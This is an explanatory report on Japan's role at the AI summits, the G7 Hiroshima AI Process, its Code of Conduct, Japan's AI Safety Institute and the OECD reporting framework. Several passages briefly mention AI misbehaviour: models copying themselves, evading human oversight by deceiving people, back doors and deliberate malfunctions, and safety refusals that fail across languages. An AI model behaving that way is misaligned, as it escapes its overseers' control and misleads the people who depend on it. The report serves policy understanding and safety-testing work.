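# Japan at the AI summits: who spoke for it at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and what they said

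## 2023: the Hiroshima AI Process and the Bletchley summit

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. Britain hosted the first in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Japan took part in all four.

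Japan came to the first summit, at Bletchley, with its own project already under way. Six months earlier, as president of the Group of Seven (G7), it had started the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the group's members work out rules for advanced AI. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part, and the presidency rotates every year. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan presents the Process and the summits on the same page of *Economic Diplomacy*, and Japan used the summits largely to win support for the Process.

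### Who speaks for Japan on AI

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), whose responsibilities include telecommunications, leads on the Hiroshima AI Process with the foreign ministry. At a meeting of the AI Strategy Council, the government's panel of outside experts, on 7 November 2023, Takaichi Sanae (Japanese names put the surname first) gave the two ministries the main credit for the G7 texts. She was then minister for science and technology policy and later became prime minister. Her remarks are in the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第6回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023).

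The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and MIC jointly write guidelines for Japanese AI businesses, the Cabinet Office handles domestic AI policy, and the Digital Agency contributes to the G7 talks. Prime Minister Kishida Fumio gave the job of coordinating them to Murai Hideki, at first his special adviser and by December 2023 a deputy chief cabinet secretary, as Asia News Network reported in *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (2023).

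The English titles of Japanese office-holders are easy to misread, and they matter for judging whom Japan sent to each summit.

| English title | Japanese title | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | *daijin* | Politician who heads the ministry and sits in the cabinet |
| State Minister | *fuku-daijin* | Politician who ranks directly below the minister |
| Parliamentary Vice-Minister | *daijin seimukan* | Politician who ranks below the State Minister |
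| Administrative Vice-Minister | *jimu jikan* | Career civil servant who heads the ministry's permanent staff |

A "Minister of State" is a full member of the cabinet (Takaichi was one), while a "State Minister" is a deputy. "Vice-Minister" without "Parliamentary" usually means a career official.

### From a working lunch to a code for developers

Japan had tried something similar twice before, both times as chair. 上河辺 (2023), in *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*, a report for the Japanese institute JIPDEC, describes how Japan's communications minister proposed guidelines for AI research and development at a G7 ministers' meeting in Takamatsu in April 2016. In 2019 the government adopted a set of principles for "human-centric" AI and put them to the G20, the larger group that includes China and India.

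By 2023 ChatGPT was prompting Japan's diplomacy on AI. On 10 April Kishida met Sam Altman, the head of its maker, OpenAI. Kihara Seiji, then a deputy chief cabinet secretary, sat in on the meeting and wrote in his constituency newsletter, *せいじ便り 94号* (2023), that Kishida had taken the lead among G7 leaders in meeting Altman. He reasoned that the government should hear from developers first, and that a technology which crosses borders needs international rules.

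The Process began over lunch on 19 May 2023, when the G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima, spent about 80 minutes discussing the world economy, trade and digital policy. According to the official summary, the Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), they agreed that generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) needed governance in line with G7 values. They told their ministers to take up the subject quickly under the name "Hiroshima AI Process" and to produce results that year.

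The ministers issued a first statement on 7 September. On 9 October, Kishida gave the keynote at a session on AI in Kyoto, which the Prime Minister's Office of Japan published as *Internet Governance Forum 2023* (2023). The main result of the year came on 30 October, when the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) welcomed a set of International Guiding Principles and an International Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The leaders called on developers to commit to the Code and gave ministers until the end of the year to finish a wider policy framework and a work plan. They closed by looking forward to Britain's summit at Bletchley, which opened two days later. Japan could therefore go there with a text that seven governments had already approved.

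The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* expands on the Guiding Principles in eleven actions. Some are broad and vague, such as giving priority to AI that helps with climate change, health and education. Others are specific enough to check. Developers should test their systems at several points, especially before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. The methods include red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Testers should look for dangers including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. For every significant new release, developers should publish a report on what the system can and cannot do, including the red-teaming results. They should also give users a way to recognise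 AI-made content, such as watermarks, where technically feasible.

All of this is voluntary. The Code is, in its own words, "voluntary guidance", which each jurisdiction may apply in its own way, and it provides for no penalty. On monitoring, the G7 promised only to develop proposals, which led to the Reporting Framework that the OECD has run since February 2025. Yet the Government of Japan, in an English article about the Process, describes the Code as a list of actions "that AI developers must abide by". The voluntary approach suited the Japanese government well enough. Nishimura Yasutoshi, then the economy and industry minister, told the AI Strategy Council in writing that rules should balance innovation with discipline and should not be uniform regulation imposed in advance.

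In the government's article, Matsuo Yutaka, the University of Tokyo professor who chairs the council, defended the Code's wording. He said the drafters kept the language fairly abstract so that parties with different views could sign up, and he considered it a great achievement that they included any specifics at all. That seems fair for a text that seven governments and the EU agreed on in five months. But a company can endorse the Code and still have wide latitude over what it does, because phrases like "as appropriate" qualify many of the concrete requests.

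Ministers completed the package on 1 December 2023, in an online meeting under MIC's minister, Suzuki Junji, and the G7 leaders endorsed it later that month. The Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework has four parts:

- an analysis of the priority risks and opportunities of generative AI
- Guiding Principles for everyone involved with AI
- the Code of Conduct for developers
- joint projects, including research to counter disinformation

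The second part, the main change since October, extended the Principles beyond developers to users, whom the G7 asked to learn about risks such as disinformation. According to Asia News Network, a member of the AI Strategy Council had complained on 7 November that the October Principles hardly covered disinformation, although it was the G7 governments' top concern in a survey by Japan.

The Government of Japan calls the framework the world's first international one of its kind. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, make the narrower claim that it was the first policy package for responsible AI development that the democratic leaders of the G7 had agreed on. The narrower claim is safer because the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had adopted principles on AI in 2019, and the Code builds on them. Japan could fairly call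 the Code the first agreed international code for the makers of the most advanced AI systems.

### Japan at Bletchley

The British government, by contrast, wanted countries to agree on the dangers of "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence, and on what to do next. About 150 people attended the summit on 1 and 2 November, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, was there, as were Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission and Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni.

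Kishida joined the leaders' session on 2 November by video from his office in Tokyo. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, reports this in one sentence and does not explain his absence or include what he said. His calendar, *The Prime Minister in Action in November 2023* (2023), shows him in Manila the next day. Also on 2 November, his cabinet approved an economic package that included money for computing power and developing AI models.

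Only summaries of his remarks are public, although his office published the text of his Kyoto keynote. The summaries are short but consistent. The Japan Times reported that he referred to the G7 statement of 30 October and announced a plan to finish the policy framework and the work plan by the end of the year. The G7 leaders had already set both deadlines in that statement. According to the Government of Japan, he said he wanted to cooperate closely with efforts such as the British summit so that the resulting rules would serve all countries.

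*「広島ＡＩプロセスに関するＧ７首脳声明」の発出* (2023), a third summary, shows more clearly how officials in Tokyo saw the event. In this joint note of 7 November, the foreign ministry and MIC mention Kishida's appearance in a footnote to their account of the G7 statement and describe it as part of their "outreach", meaning the promotion of the Process to countries outside the G7.

The only direct quotation from Kishida in circulation comes from a 2023 blog post, *Weak in Leading AI Regulation*, which cites no source for it. In the quotation, Kishida speaks as chair of the G7 and says he firmly believes the Process will provide common ground for global AI rules. This is consistent with the official summaries, but the wording is best treated as a paraphrase.

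The blogger quoted Kishida to disagree with him, citing Cabinet Office data that put Japan's budget for dealing with AI risks at ¥1.06 billion, against ¥60.1 billion for promoting AI use and ¥56.8 billion for developing AI. The blogger concluded that Japan was too weak to lead the world on regulation. Matsuo also saw Japan leaning towards development and use, but judged that its parallel work on safety placed it between the promoters and the regulators. Budgets are a crude measure, since writing rules costs far less than buying computers. Still, a gap that large makes it hard to believe that Japan gave managing risks and promoting AI equal weight at home.

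Komori Takuo, the Parliamentary Vice-Minister, two ranks below the minister, was the politician who represented MIC in person. He attended the ministerial meeting, whose agenda covered a common understanding of frontier risks, future cooperation, and the opportunities that AI offers worldwide. According to MIC's *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023), he spoke on the last of these, discussing a society without language barriers and VoiceTra, a speech translation app from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology. MIC does not mention any remarks by him on frontier risks.

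His meetings on the margins probably mattered more. Komori held bilateral talks with these politicians and officials:

- **Britain:** Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, and Viscount Camrose, a junior minister in her department
- **Italy:** Adolfo Urso, the minister for business
- **United States:** Nathaniel Fick, the ambassador at large for cyberspace and digital policy
- **Australia:** Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science

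Komori's meetings covered, among other subjects, how to take the Hiroshima AI Process forward. Italy was about to take over the G7 presidency, and with it the chair of the process. Australia, which is outside the G7, was the kind of country Japan hoped to bring in. Japan set up the Friends Group for such countries in May 2024. Although Komori was junior in rank, three of the five people he met were full ministers.

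### What Japan agreed to, and with whom

On the first day, Japan signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) with 27 other countries, including China, and the European Union. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or because people fail to control them. They resolved to identify shared risks and build a scientific understanding of them, develop risk-based policies at home, support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and meet again in 2024. The declaration allows national approaches to differ, sets no penalties and no deadline other than the next meeting, and does not require Japan to pass a law.

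The leaders' session on 2 November was smaller and went further. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Japan among ten countries that took part, along with the European Union and ten AI companies. None of the companies was Japanese, and China is not on the list. The governments planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in their own ability to test advanced models, to share results where they safely could, and to work towards common testing methods. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute as its contribution. Of everything Japan endorsed at Bletchley, this plan had the most practical bearing on what it did next. Japan set up its own safety institute, J-AISI, in February 2024.

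The G7's Code and the Bletchley Declaration both address extreme risks from AI. The Code covers weapons, hacking and self-copying models, and the Declaration's main concerns are cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of control. A member of the AI Strategy Council said on 7 November that the Hiroshima Process and the British summit both dealt with highly advanced, high-risk systems, while Japan's domestic guidelines covered a broader range of AI.

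The G7 wrote the Code for companies, telling them what to do at each stage of a system's life, while governments at Bletchley mostly talked to each other about what the dangers were and how states might learn to measure them. Which countries took part also affected the language. Under the Code, developers should not build systems that undermine democratic values. The Declaration, which China signed, unsurprisingly does not contain the word "democracy".

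This meant that Japan could promote the Code at Bletchley but was unlikely to get it adopted there. In the Declaration, the countries at the summit noted only the relevance of cooperation on "common principles and codes of conduct", without naming Hiroshima. Britain was more supportive in its chair's summary, reporting that it and other countries welcomed the G7's work under Japan's presidency, and that participants expected the Principles and the Code to "establish a baseline for developers" at the forefront of AI. This is a real endorsement, but it comes from the host's own account of the discussion, in which Britain also mentioned rival or parallel schemes from China, South Korea and the African Union.

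By then, South Korea had agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France had agreed to host the next full one. Japan's G7 presidency would end before either. Murai told the AI Strategy Council on 7 November that the Process had started because Japan held that presidency, and that the government meant to continue the Process the following year and beyond.

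## 2024: the Japan AI Safety Institute and the Seoul summit

Kishida ordered the creation of a Japanese safety institute in December 2023, at the seventh meeting of the AI Strategy Council, about a month after Bletchley. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute, says Japan followed Britain and the United States, which had set up institutes in response to the summit. The government first aimed for January 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024*, but J-AISI opened on 14 February.

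### What J-AISI is for

J-AISI is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) oversees with the Digital Agency, according to METI's notice *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024). Nine ministries and government offices backed it at the launch, including the Cabinet Office, the internal affairs and communications ministry, the foreign ministry, the police and the defence ministry. By 2026 J-AISI counted twelve ministries and offices, along with five research and technical bodies.

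The institute's first director is Murakami Akiko. She joined IBM Japan's research laboratory in 1999 and moved to the insurer Sompo Japan in 2021, according to an English profile from J-AISI (2025). She has stayed in insurance while running the institute, and J-AISI's July 2026 overview, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), lists her as group chief data officer of Sompo Holdings.

The ministry gave J-AISI three tasks, which it called provisional:

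- research into standards for evaluating AI safety
- work on how to carry out such evaluations
- cooperation with foreign counterparts, such as the British and American institutes

J-AISI has no regulatory power. Neither its original tasks nor later descriptions of them allow it to license a model, demand access to one or fine a company. The Digital Agency's *我が国及び諸外国における生成AIに係る動向* (2025) calls it a body that supports public and private efforts to promote the safe use of AI. According to J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025), ministries set policy and give it directives, while it investigates and advises. Under the Cabinet Office's 2026 plan, it would move closer to law-making, but only as a technical adviser. It would help the government draft voluntary or binding rules and support official investigations under Japan's AI Act of 2025 into harms such as deepfakes.

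Britain built its institute so that the government could test the most advanced models itself. The American institute writes technical standards and has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. J-AISI began with the ordinary business that makes or uses AI. Its definition of AI safety covers fairness, privacy, security and transparency, and it set out from the start to "both address risks and drive innovation". The Cabinet Office compared the three in April 2026:

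| | Japan | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up | February 2024 | November 2023 | February 2024 |
| Present name | Japan AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (since February 2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (since June 2025) |
| Home | IPA | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department |
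| Staff | 31, including people with other posts | More than 200 | About 30 (2024 figure) |
| Money | ¥380 million (supplementary budget, fiscal 2024) | £100 million at the start, about ¥20 billion | $10 million in fiscal 2024, about ¥1.5 billion |
| Main work | Guides for businesses | Tests and a testing platform for frontier models | Pre-release tests and technical standards |

The budget figures cover different things, so they are not exactly comparable, but the gap with Britain would remain under any accounting method. The American staff figure is probably out of date, since J-AISI itself puts the number at about 60.

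### J-AISI in 2026

In an assessment attached to its plan, the Cabinet Office judged that J-AISI did not have the means to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations. It said J-AISI had also failed to become the command centre for Japan's national research institutes and merely used their results. The National Institute of Informatics, for example, created data for making the output of Japanese-language models safer, and J-AISI gave the data to other countries under its own name. J-AISI also released under its own name a tool, developed by NEC and other contractors, that automatically checks whether an AI system produces harmful output. J-AISI did not examine models for back doors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer people's opinions. The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of staff and money, which had left J-AISI producing only guides for companies.

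J-AISI gives a more favourable account of its work in *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). It says it developed an open-source evaluation tool, released in September 2025, apparently the same one the Cabinet Office credits to contractors. It published guides to safety evaluation and red-teaming in September 2024 and revised both in March 2025. A handbook on responding to AI incidents came out in January 2026. More than 30 organisations have joined its working groups, which cover robotics, healthcare, data quality and the certification of AI systems. This work should help Japanese companies learn how to test a chatbot. But J-AISI lists in-house evaluation of AI, including the misuse of frontier models, among its future plans. It says limits on civil servants' pay make it hard to hire the people it needs.

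J-AISI's closest link to a leading developer is a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. They signed it on 29 October 2025, the day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Takaichi, by then prime minister. They agreed to share information about evaluating models and to develop tests. The Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to eventually evaluate new products from companies that have signed such memoranda. Britain already has early access to the latest models for safety testing, and its AI minister confirmed in October 2026 that it would keep that access, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*.

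Takaichi told her ministers on 19 December 2025 to aim for a J-AISI staff of 200, similar to its British counterpart. The government put ¥8.8 billion into strengthening the institute through that year's supplementary budget, more than twenty times the sum in the table. Under the Cabinet Office's more cautious roadmap, J-AISI would have 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, half of what Takaichi asked for. In February officials began asking other ministries to lend staff.

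J-AISI's purpose has also shifted. Murakami (2026) said in a May presentation, *AISIの活動紹介*, that the institute exists to make Japan the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI in, by having the knowledge and technology that trustworthy AI requires. She listed preventing threats to life, property and national security last of its three roles, after the spread of good AI products and the competitiveness of Japanese industry. That order is unusual for a safety institute, though it follows the wording of the government's AI plan. Ministers may soon give security more weight. A draft revision of the plan in June 2026 stressed AI-enabled cyberattacks and closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers, according to the Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

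### The Friends Group

J-AISI was three months old when Kishida launched the Friends Group on 2 May 2024, at an event alongside the OECD's annual ministerial meeting in Paris. The group started with 49 countries and regions, mainly OECD members.

Kishida argued that because AI affects all of humanity, many countries need a common understanding of it. The foreign ministry's Japanese text of his remarks defines the group as a voluntary framework for countries that endorse the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process. Members would work together to put the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct into practice, though Kishida did not say how. The Code is meant for companies, so governments that joined the group took on no specific duty, which presumably made it easier to recruit 49 of them. Kishida also described the Principles and the Code as obligations that AI developers should observe, although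 the Code is voluntary.

He also said Japan would support technical projects through a new Tokyo centre of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body of governments and experts. To counter disinformation, it would also back technology for checking who had created a piece of information.

### Kishida's message to Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired the leaders' session, which was held online on the first evening and lasted an hour and 42 minutes. Kishida sent a video message, and this time his office published the whole text.

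Kishida (2024) began his *AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session Video Message* by regretting that he could not take part "in real time". He gave no reason, and neither does the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, which follows his message closely.

He then called for international governance to reduce the risks of AI so that people could make the most of its opportunities. The only risk he named was disinformation, an odd choice for a summit that grew out of worries about weapons and loss of control. G7 governments had, however, named it as their main concern in Japan's 2023 survey.

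Most of the message was about the Hiroshima AI Process. Kishida said that the Principles and the Code had helped to reduce specific risks from AI, but he offered no evidence, and the Code was less than seven months old. He reported the launch of the Friends Group and pointed out that it included every country and region represented at the session, so he was speaking to governments that had already endorsed the Process. China was not at the leaders' session.

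He then made the central claim of his message, that the summit's work and the Process were "complementary to one another". His reason was that companies would be more likely to apply the Code if international discussion of AI safety went deeper. He did not spell out the connection. A plausible explanation is that the Code calls for tests of dangerous abilities but contains no test procedures, so companies would know better what it requires of them if governments and scientists at the summits agreed on how to measure such abilities. The argument also suited Japan diplomatically, because it gave the summits a supporting role in a project that Japan had started.

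Kishida presented two pieces of domestic work. The AI Guidelines for Business, which MIC and the economy ministry had published in April, merged Japan's earlier AI guidelines and incorporated the results of the Process. They set out ten principles, including safety, fairness, transparency and innovation, and give separate advice for AI developers, providers and users. Under the guidelines, companies that deal with advanced systems should also follow the Hiroshima Guiding Principles. Like the Code, the guidelines are voluntary. Kishida said they would help a wide range of businesses use AI while dealing with its risks.

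Last, he introduced J-AISI, which would work with foreign partners towards "interoperable safety evaluation methodologies", so that an evaluation done in one country makes sense in another even if the rules differ. J-AISI had already begun this work with the United States. In April 2024 it published the first part of a "crosswalk", which matches the terms and concepts in Japan's AI guidelines for business with those in the American government's framework for managing AI risk. The second part followed in September.

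### Nishida at the ministers' sessions

Nishida Shoji, a Parliamentary Vice-Minister at MIC, represented Japan in Seoul on 22 May. He held the same rank as Komori, whom MIC had sent to Bletchley.

Nishida attended two sessions, according to MIC's *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024). In the session on strengthening AI safety, he introduced J-AISI and said that it would work with international partners to establish an interoperable standard for assessing AI risk. An interoperable standard sounds more ambitious than Kishida's "methodologies", but MIC gives only a summary, so the difference may just be in the wording. Nishida also said that Kishida had announced the progress of the Friends Group. The other session covered energy use, jobs and disinformation, and MIC does not report any remarks by him there.

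MIC mentions one bilateral meeting, with Stefan Schnorr, a state secretary at Germany's Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport. The meeting covered the summit's results and the future of the Hiroshima AI Process, to which Germany already belonged. Komori had held more meetings at Bletchley. J-AISI also held its own talks in Seoul and met other countries' institutes at a forum alongside the summit.

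### What Japan agreed to in Seoul

Japan joined three texts. None is binding, and they differ in how much they gave Japan.

The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024). They acknowledged the Friends Group and said they would continue to support putting the Hiroshima Code of Conduct into practice. The Bletchley Declaration had not named the Code. With China absent, the leaders also promised to protect and promote "democratic values".

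Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) the next day. It does not mention Hiroshima, the Code or the Friends Group. Japan had won explicit support from a few close partners, six of them fellow G7 members, but not from the larger group, which included India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. China attended the ministers' sessions but did not adopt the statement.

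The ministers went further than Kishida had in describing the dangers of AI. They named AI that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and AI that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. The ministers also expected their safety institutes to share good practice and test data and to work on common guidelines for testing. They added that testing methods should take account of different cultures and languages, an area in which Japan later specialised.

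The third text, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, is an annex to the leaders' Declaration. In it the same eleven signatories expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for the science of AI safety. The UK government used stronger language in *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), saying that the agreement had "committed" countries to work together on launching one. The signatories set no date or budget and listed steps that cooperation "may include", such as exchanging information about models and monitoring incidents. The network still came into being within six months.

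### J-AISI in the international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, at the invitation of the United States. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Statement of Intent but are not members, and Kenya joined without having signed it.

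The members divided their work into three tracks: the risks of AI-made content, joint testing of models, and risk assessment for advanced systems. Japan and Singapore co-chaired the session on evaluating models in several languages. The Cabinet Office describes a larger role, saying that J-AISI leads the joint testing track. Multilingual testing suits a small institute like J-AISI. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Japanese, and a team that knows the language can look for such gaps without Britain's computing power.

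The members met for a second time in Paris in February 2025, and in Vancouver in July they published reports on two rounds of joint tests. One round dealt with how to evaluate models across languages. In San Diego in December 2025, they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names, but J-AISI has kept it.

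A month later J-AISI and the Cabinet Office hosted a Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI, where safety and security agencies from several countries presented their work. In February 2026, alongside the New Delhi summit, the network released a paper on where its members agree and disagree about evaluating AI. They agreed, for example, that an evaluation should have a clear purpose.

Britain now coordinates the network, and some members have begun to cooperate in pairs. J-AISI and its South Korean counterpart held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*). The Korean side presented its policy research and model evaluation, including red-teaming of multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text.

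## 2025: the Paris summit and the first Friends Group meeting in Tokyo

France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as co-chair. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, President Emmanuel Macron wanted to talk about opportunity and investment more than risk, and over 1,000 people from more than 100 countries attended. MIC also wrote, in slides for a study group in December 2025, that the focus had moved from "safety" to "opportunity".

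### Japan's delegates in Paris

MIC names two people who represented Japan: Matsumoto Hisashi, Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs, and Imagawa Takuo, a career official who was MIC's Vice-Minister for International Affairs. Matsumoto held the same rank as Komori at Bletchley and Nishida in Seoul, but in the foreign ministry. He became digital minister in October 2025.

Leaders or deputy leaders of 31 countries attended, including Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and the US vice-president, JD Vance. MIC does not list Ishiba Shigeru, Japan's prime minister since October 2024, as a participant or mention a message from him. His predecessor, Kishida, had addressed both earlier summits by video. MIC's list of the main speakers at the leaders' session includes the heads of Google and the South Korean company Naver, but nobody from Japan.

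Matsumoto was due to speak on 11 February at a smaller event in the Paris office of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. The agenda, in the Council of Europe's *African engagement in global AI governance* (2025), allotted him five minutes for a statement after a treaty-signing ceremony and an opening by the Council's secretary general, Alain Berset. Imagawa was on the panel that followed, with ministers from Egypt and Madagascar, to discuss how African countries could play a larger part in governing AI. The agenda does not include the speakers' remarks. The foreign ministry's *Japan-France Relations* (2025) lists the ministry's 14 February release on the results of Matsumoto's visit.

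In Paris, Japan and Canada signed a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe (2025) calls the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. It was the most demanding text Japan signed there. The treaty covers the use of AI by public bodies and by companies acting for them. Governments must assess the risks to human rights, give people a way to seek redress, and set up independent oversight. For other private companies, each country can choose between applying the treaty's rules and taking "other appropriate measures", according to an April 2025 summary by the foreign ministry. The treaty does not cover national defence.

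The treaty would not bind Japan until Japan ratified it. Being able to choose how the treaty applied to private companies probably made signing easier for a government that prefers voluntary rules. Still, signing went further than anything Japan had agreed to at Bletchley and Seoul, where all its commitments were non-binding.

Another Japanese contribution in Paris dealt directly with safety. Harayama Yuko, who heads the Tokyo centre of the Global Partnership on AI, took part in an official side event on 11 February, according to NICT's *SAFE Project Outcomes* (2025). Yoshinaga Kyoko of Keio University presented the centre's work on technical safety and data governance. A colleague presented a database of technologies for dealing with AI risks, drawn from more than 500 organisations. The centre also held a session on AI agents, systems that can pursue goals with little supervision.

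### Two former ministers at a private forum's session

Two other Japanese politicians, Takaichi Sanae and Nakayama Yasuhide, wrote statements dated 11 February for a session run by the Boston Global Forum, a private American organisation. The Forum published both under the heading "AI Action Summit Conference", and a reader could easily mistake them for government statements. Neither politician held government office at the time, though Takaichi became prime minister that October.

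In *Statement from Former Japanese Minister of Economic Security Sanae Takaichi*, Takaichi (2025) supported the Forum's idea of "Government 24/7", in which governments use AI to provide services around the clock. She called for secure data systems shared across departments, AI designed around people, and international cooperation. Her main addition was the argument that AI in government creates new openings for cyberattacks and data manipulation, so governments should develop AI and security together.

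Nakayama (2025), in *Statement From Former Japanese State Minister Yasuhide NAKAYAMA*, identified himself as the Forum's representative in Japan and Taiwan. He had been a State Minister in three parts of the government, including the defence ministry. He warned that AI might one day make decisions without human control, and asked for "clear, ethical, and enforceable AI regulations". His request for enforceable rules conflicted with the Japanese government's policy of promoting a voluntary code. Neither he nor Takaichi mentioned the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan's official speakers had promoted at both earlier summits.

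Nakayama said he had planned to go to Paris with Takaichi but was joining from Japan. The Boston Global Forum's *Special Tribute to President Macron and the People of France* (2025) names both among those who presented the idea at the session. Because the list includes Nakayama, it does not prove that Takaichi was in the room.

### The Paris statement

Japan signed the summit's main text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The copy on the Canadian prime minister's website lists 58 countries, including Japan and China, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. MIC counts 62 signatories and CSIS 61, perhaps because some signed late.

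The United States and Britain are on none of these lists. A British spokesperson told the Financial Times that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. According to CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation, diversity and the environment. Japan sided with the other four G7 countries, Canada, France, Germany and Italy.

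The signatories set six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without concentrating the market in a few companies
- good effects on work and growth
- AI that is sustainable for people and the planet
- closer international coordination

They agreed to few practical steps, none of which required Japan to change its laws. Some of them launched a platform to support AI in the public interest, and together they backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency.

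On safety, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. They promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". This includes disinformation, the only risk Kishida had named in his message to the Seoul summit. They did not mention weapons or loss of control. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, had urged countries not to sign. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

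Japan had less reason to be disappointed. In a paper for CSIS, Ichikawa (2025) describes Japan's policy as a "soft-law approach" that prioritizes innovation, and sees global policy moving rapidly in the same direction around the time of the Paris summit. Japan also got the Hiroshima AI Process into the text, and China for the first time signed a summit text that mentioned it. But the support was weak, because the signatories only acknowledged the Process in a long list of international work on AI, alongside UN resolutions and the African Union's AI strategy.

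### The Reporting Framework

Japan's project made more practical progress on 7 February, three days before the summit, when the OECD launched the Reporting Framework at a side event at its Paris headquarters. G7 ministers had agreed in March 2024 to create a way to monitor how companies apply the Code of Conduct. After a trial with AI organisations, the G7 finalised the questionnaire that December, under Italy's presidency.

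A developer fills in the questionnaire on an OECD website. Some questions need only a yes or no, while others ask for an explanation. Teramura and Iida (2025), in *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework*, a presentation by two MIC officials, set out its seven parts:

1. **Identifying risks:** how the organisation defines and classifies the risks of AI
2. **Managing risks and security:** how it deals with risks and vulnerabilities throughout a system's life
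3. **Transparency:** how it shares the results of its risk evaluations
4. **Governance and incidents:** whether it tells users or the public about its risk policies
5. **Marking AI-made content:** whether it uses labels, watermarks or other means to help users recognise such content
6. **Research and investment:** how it supports work on safety and on tracing the origin of content
7. **Wider benefits:** whether it helps people understand what AI can and cannot do

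Organisations can take part if they are based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that follows the OECD's AI principles. They must answer every question, give accurate information and report once a year. The OECD lists them by name and publishes their answers in full.

The first 19 reports came out on 22 April 2025, seven of them from Japanese companies. By November there were 24:

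| Country | Organisations that had reported by November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Japan (9) | ABEJA, Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, SoftBank |
| United States (7) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, West Lake Research and Education Service |
| Canada (2) | TELUS, TELUS Digital |
| Germany (2) | Data Privacy and AI, KYP.ai |
| Others (4) | AI21 (Israel), Fayston Preparatory School (South Korea), Milestone (Denmark), MGOIT (Romania) |

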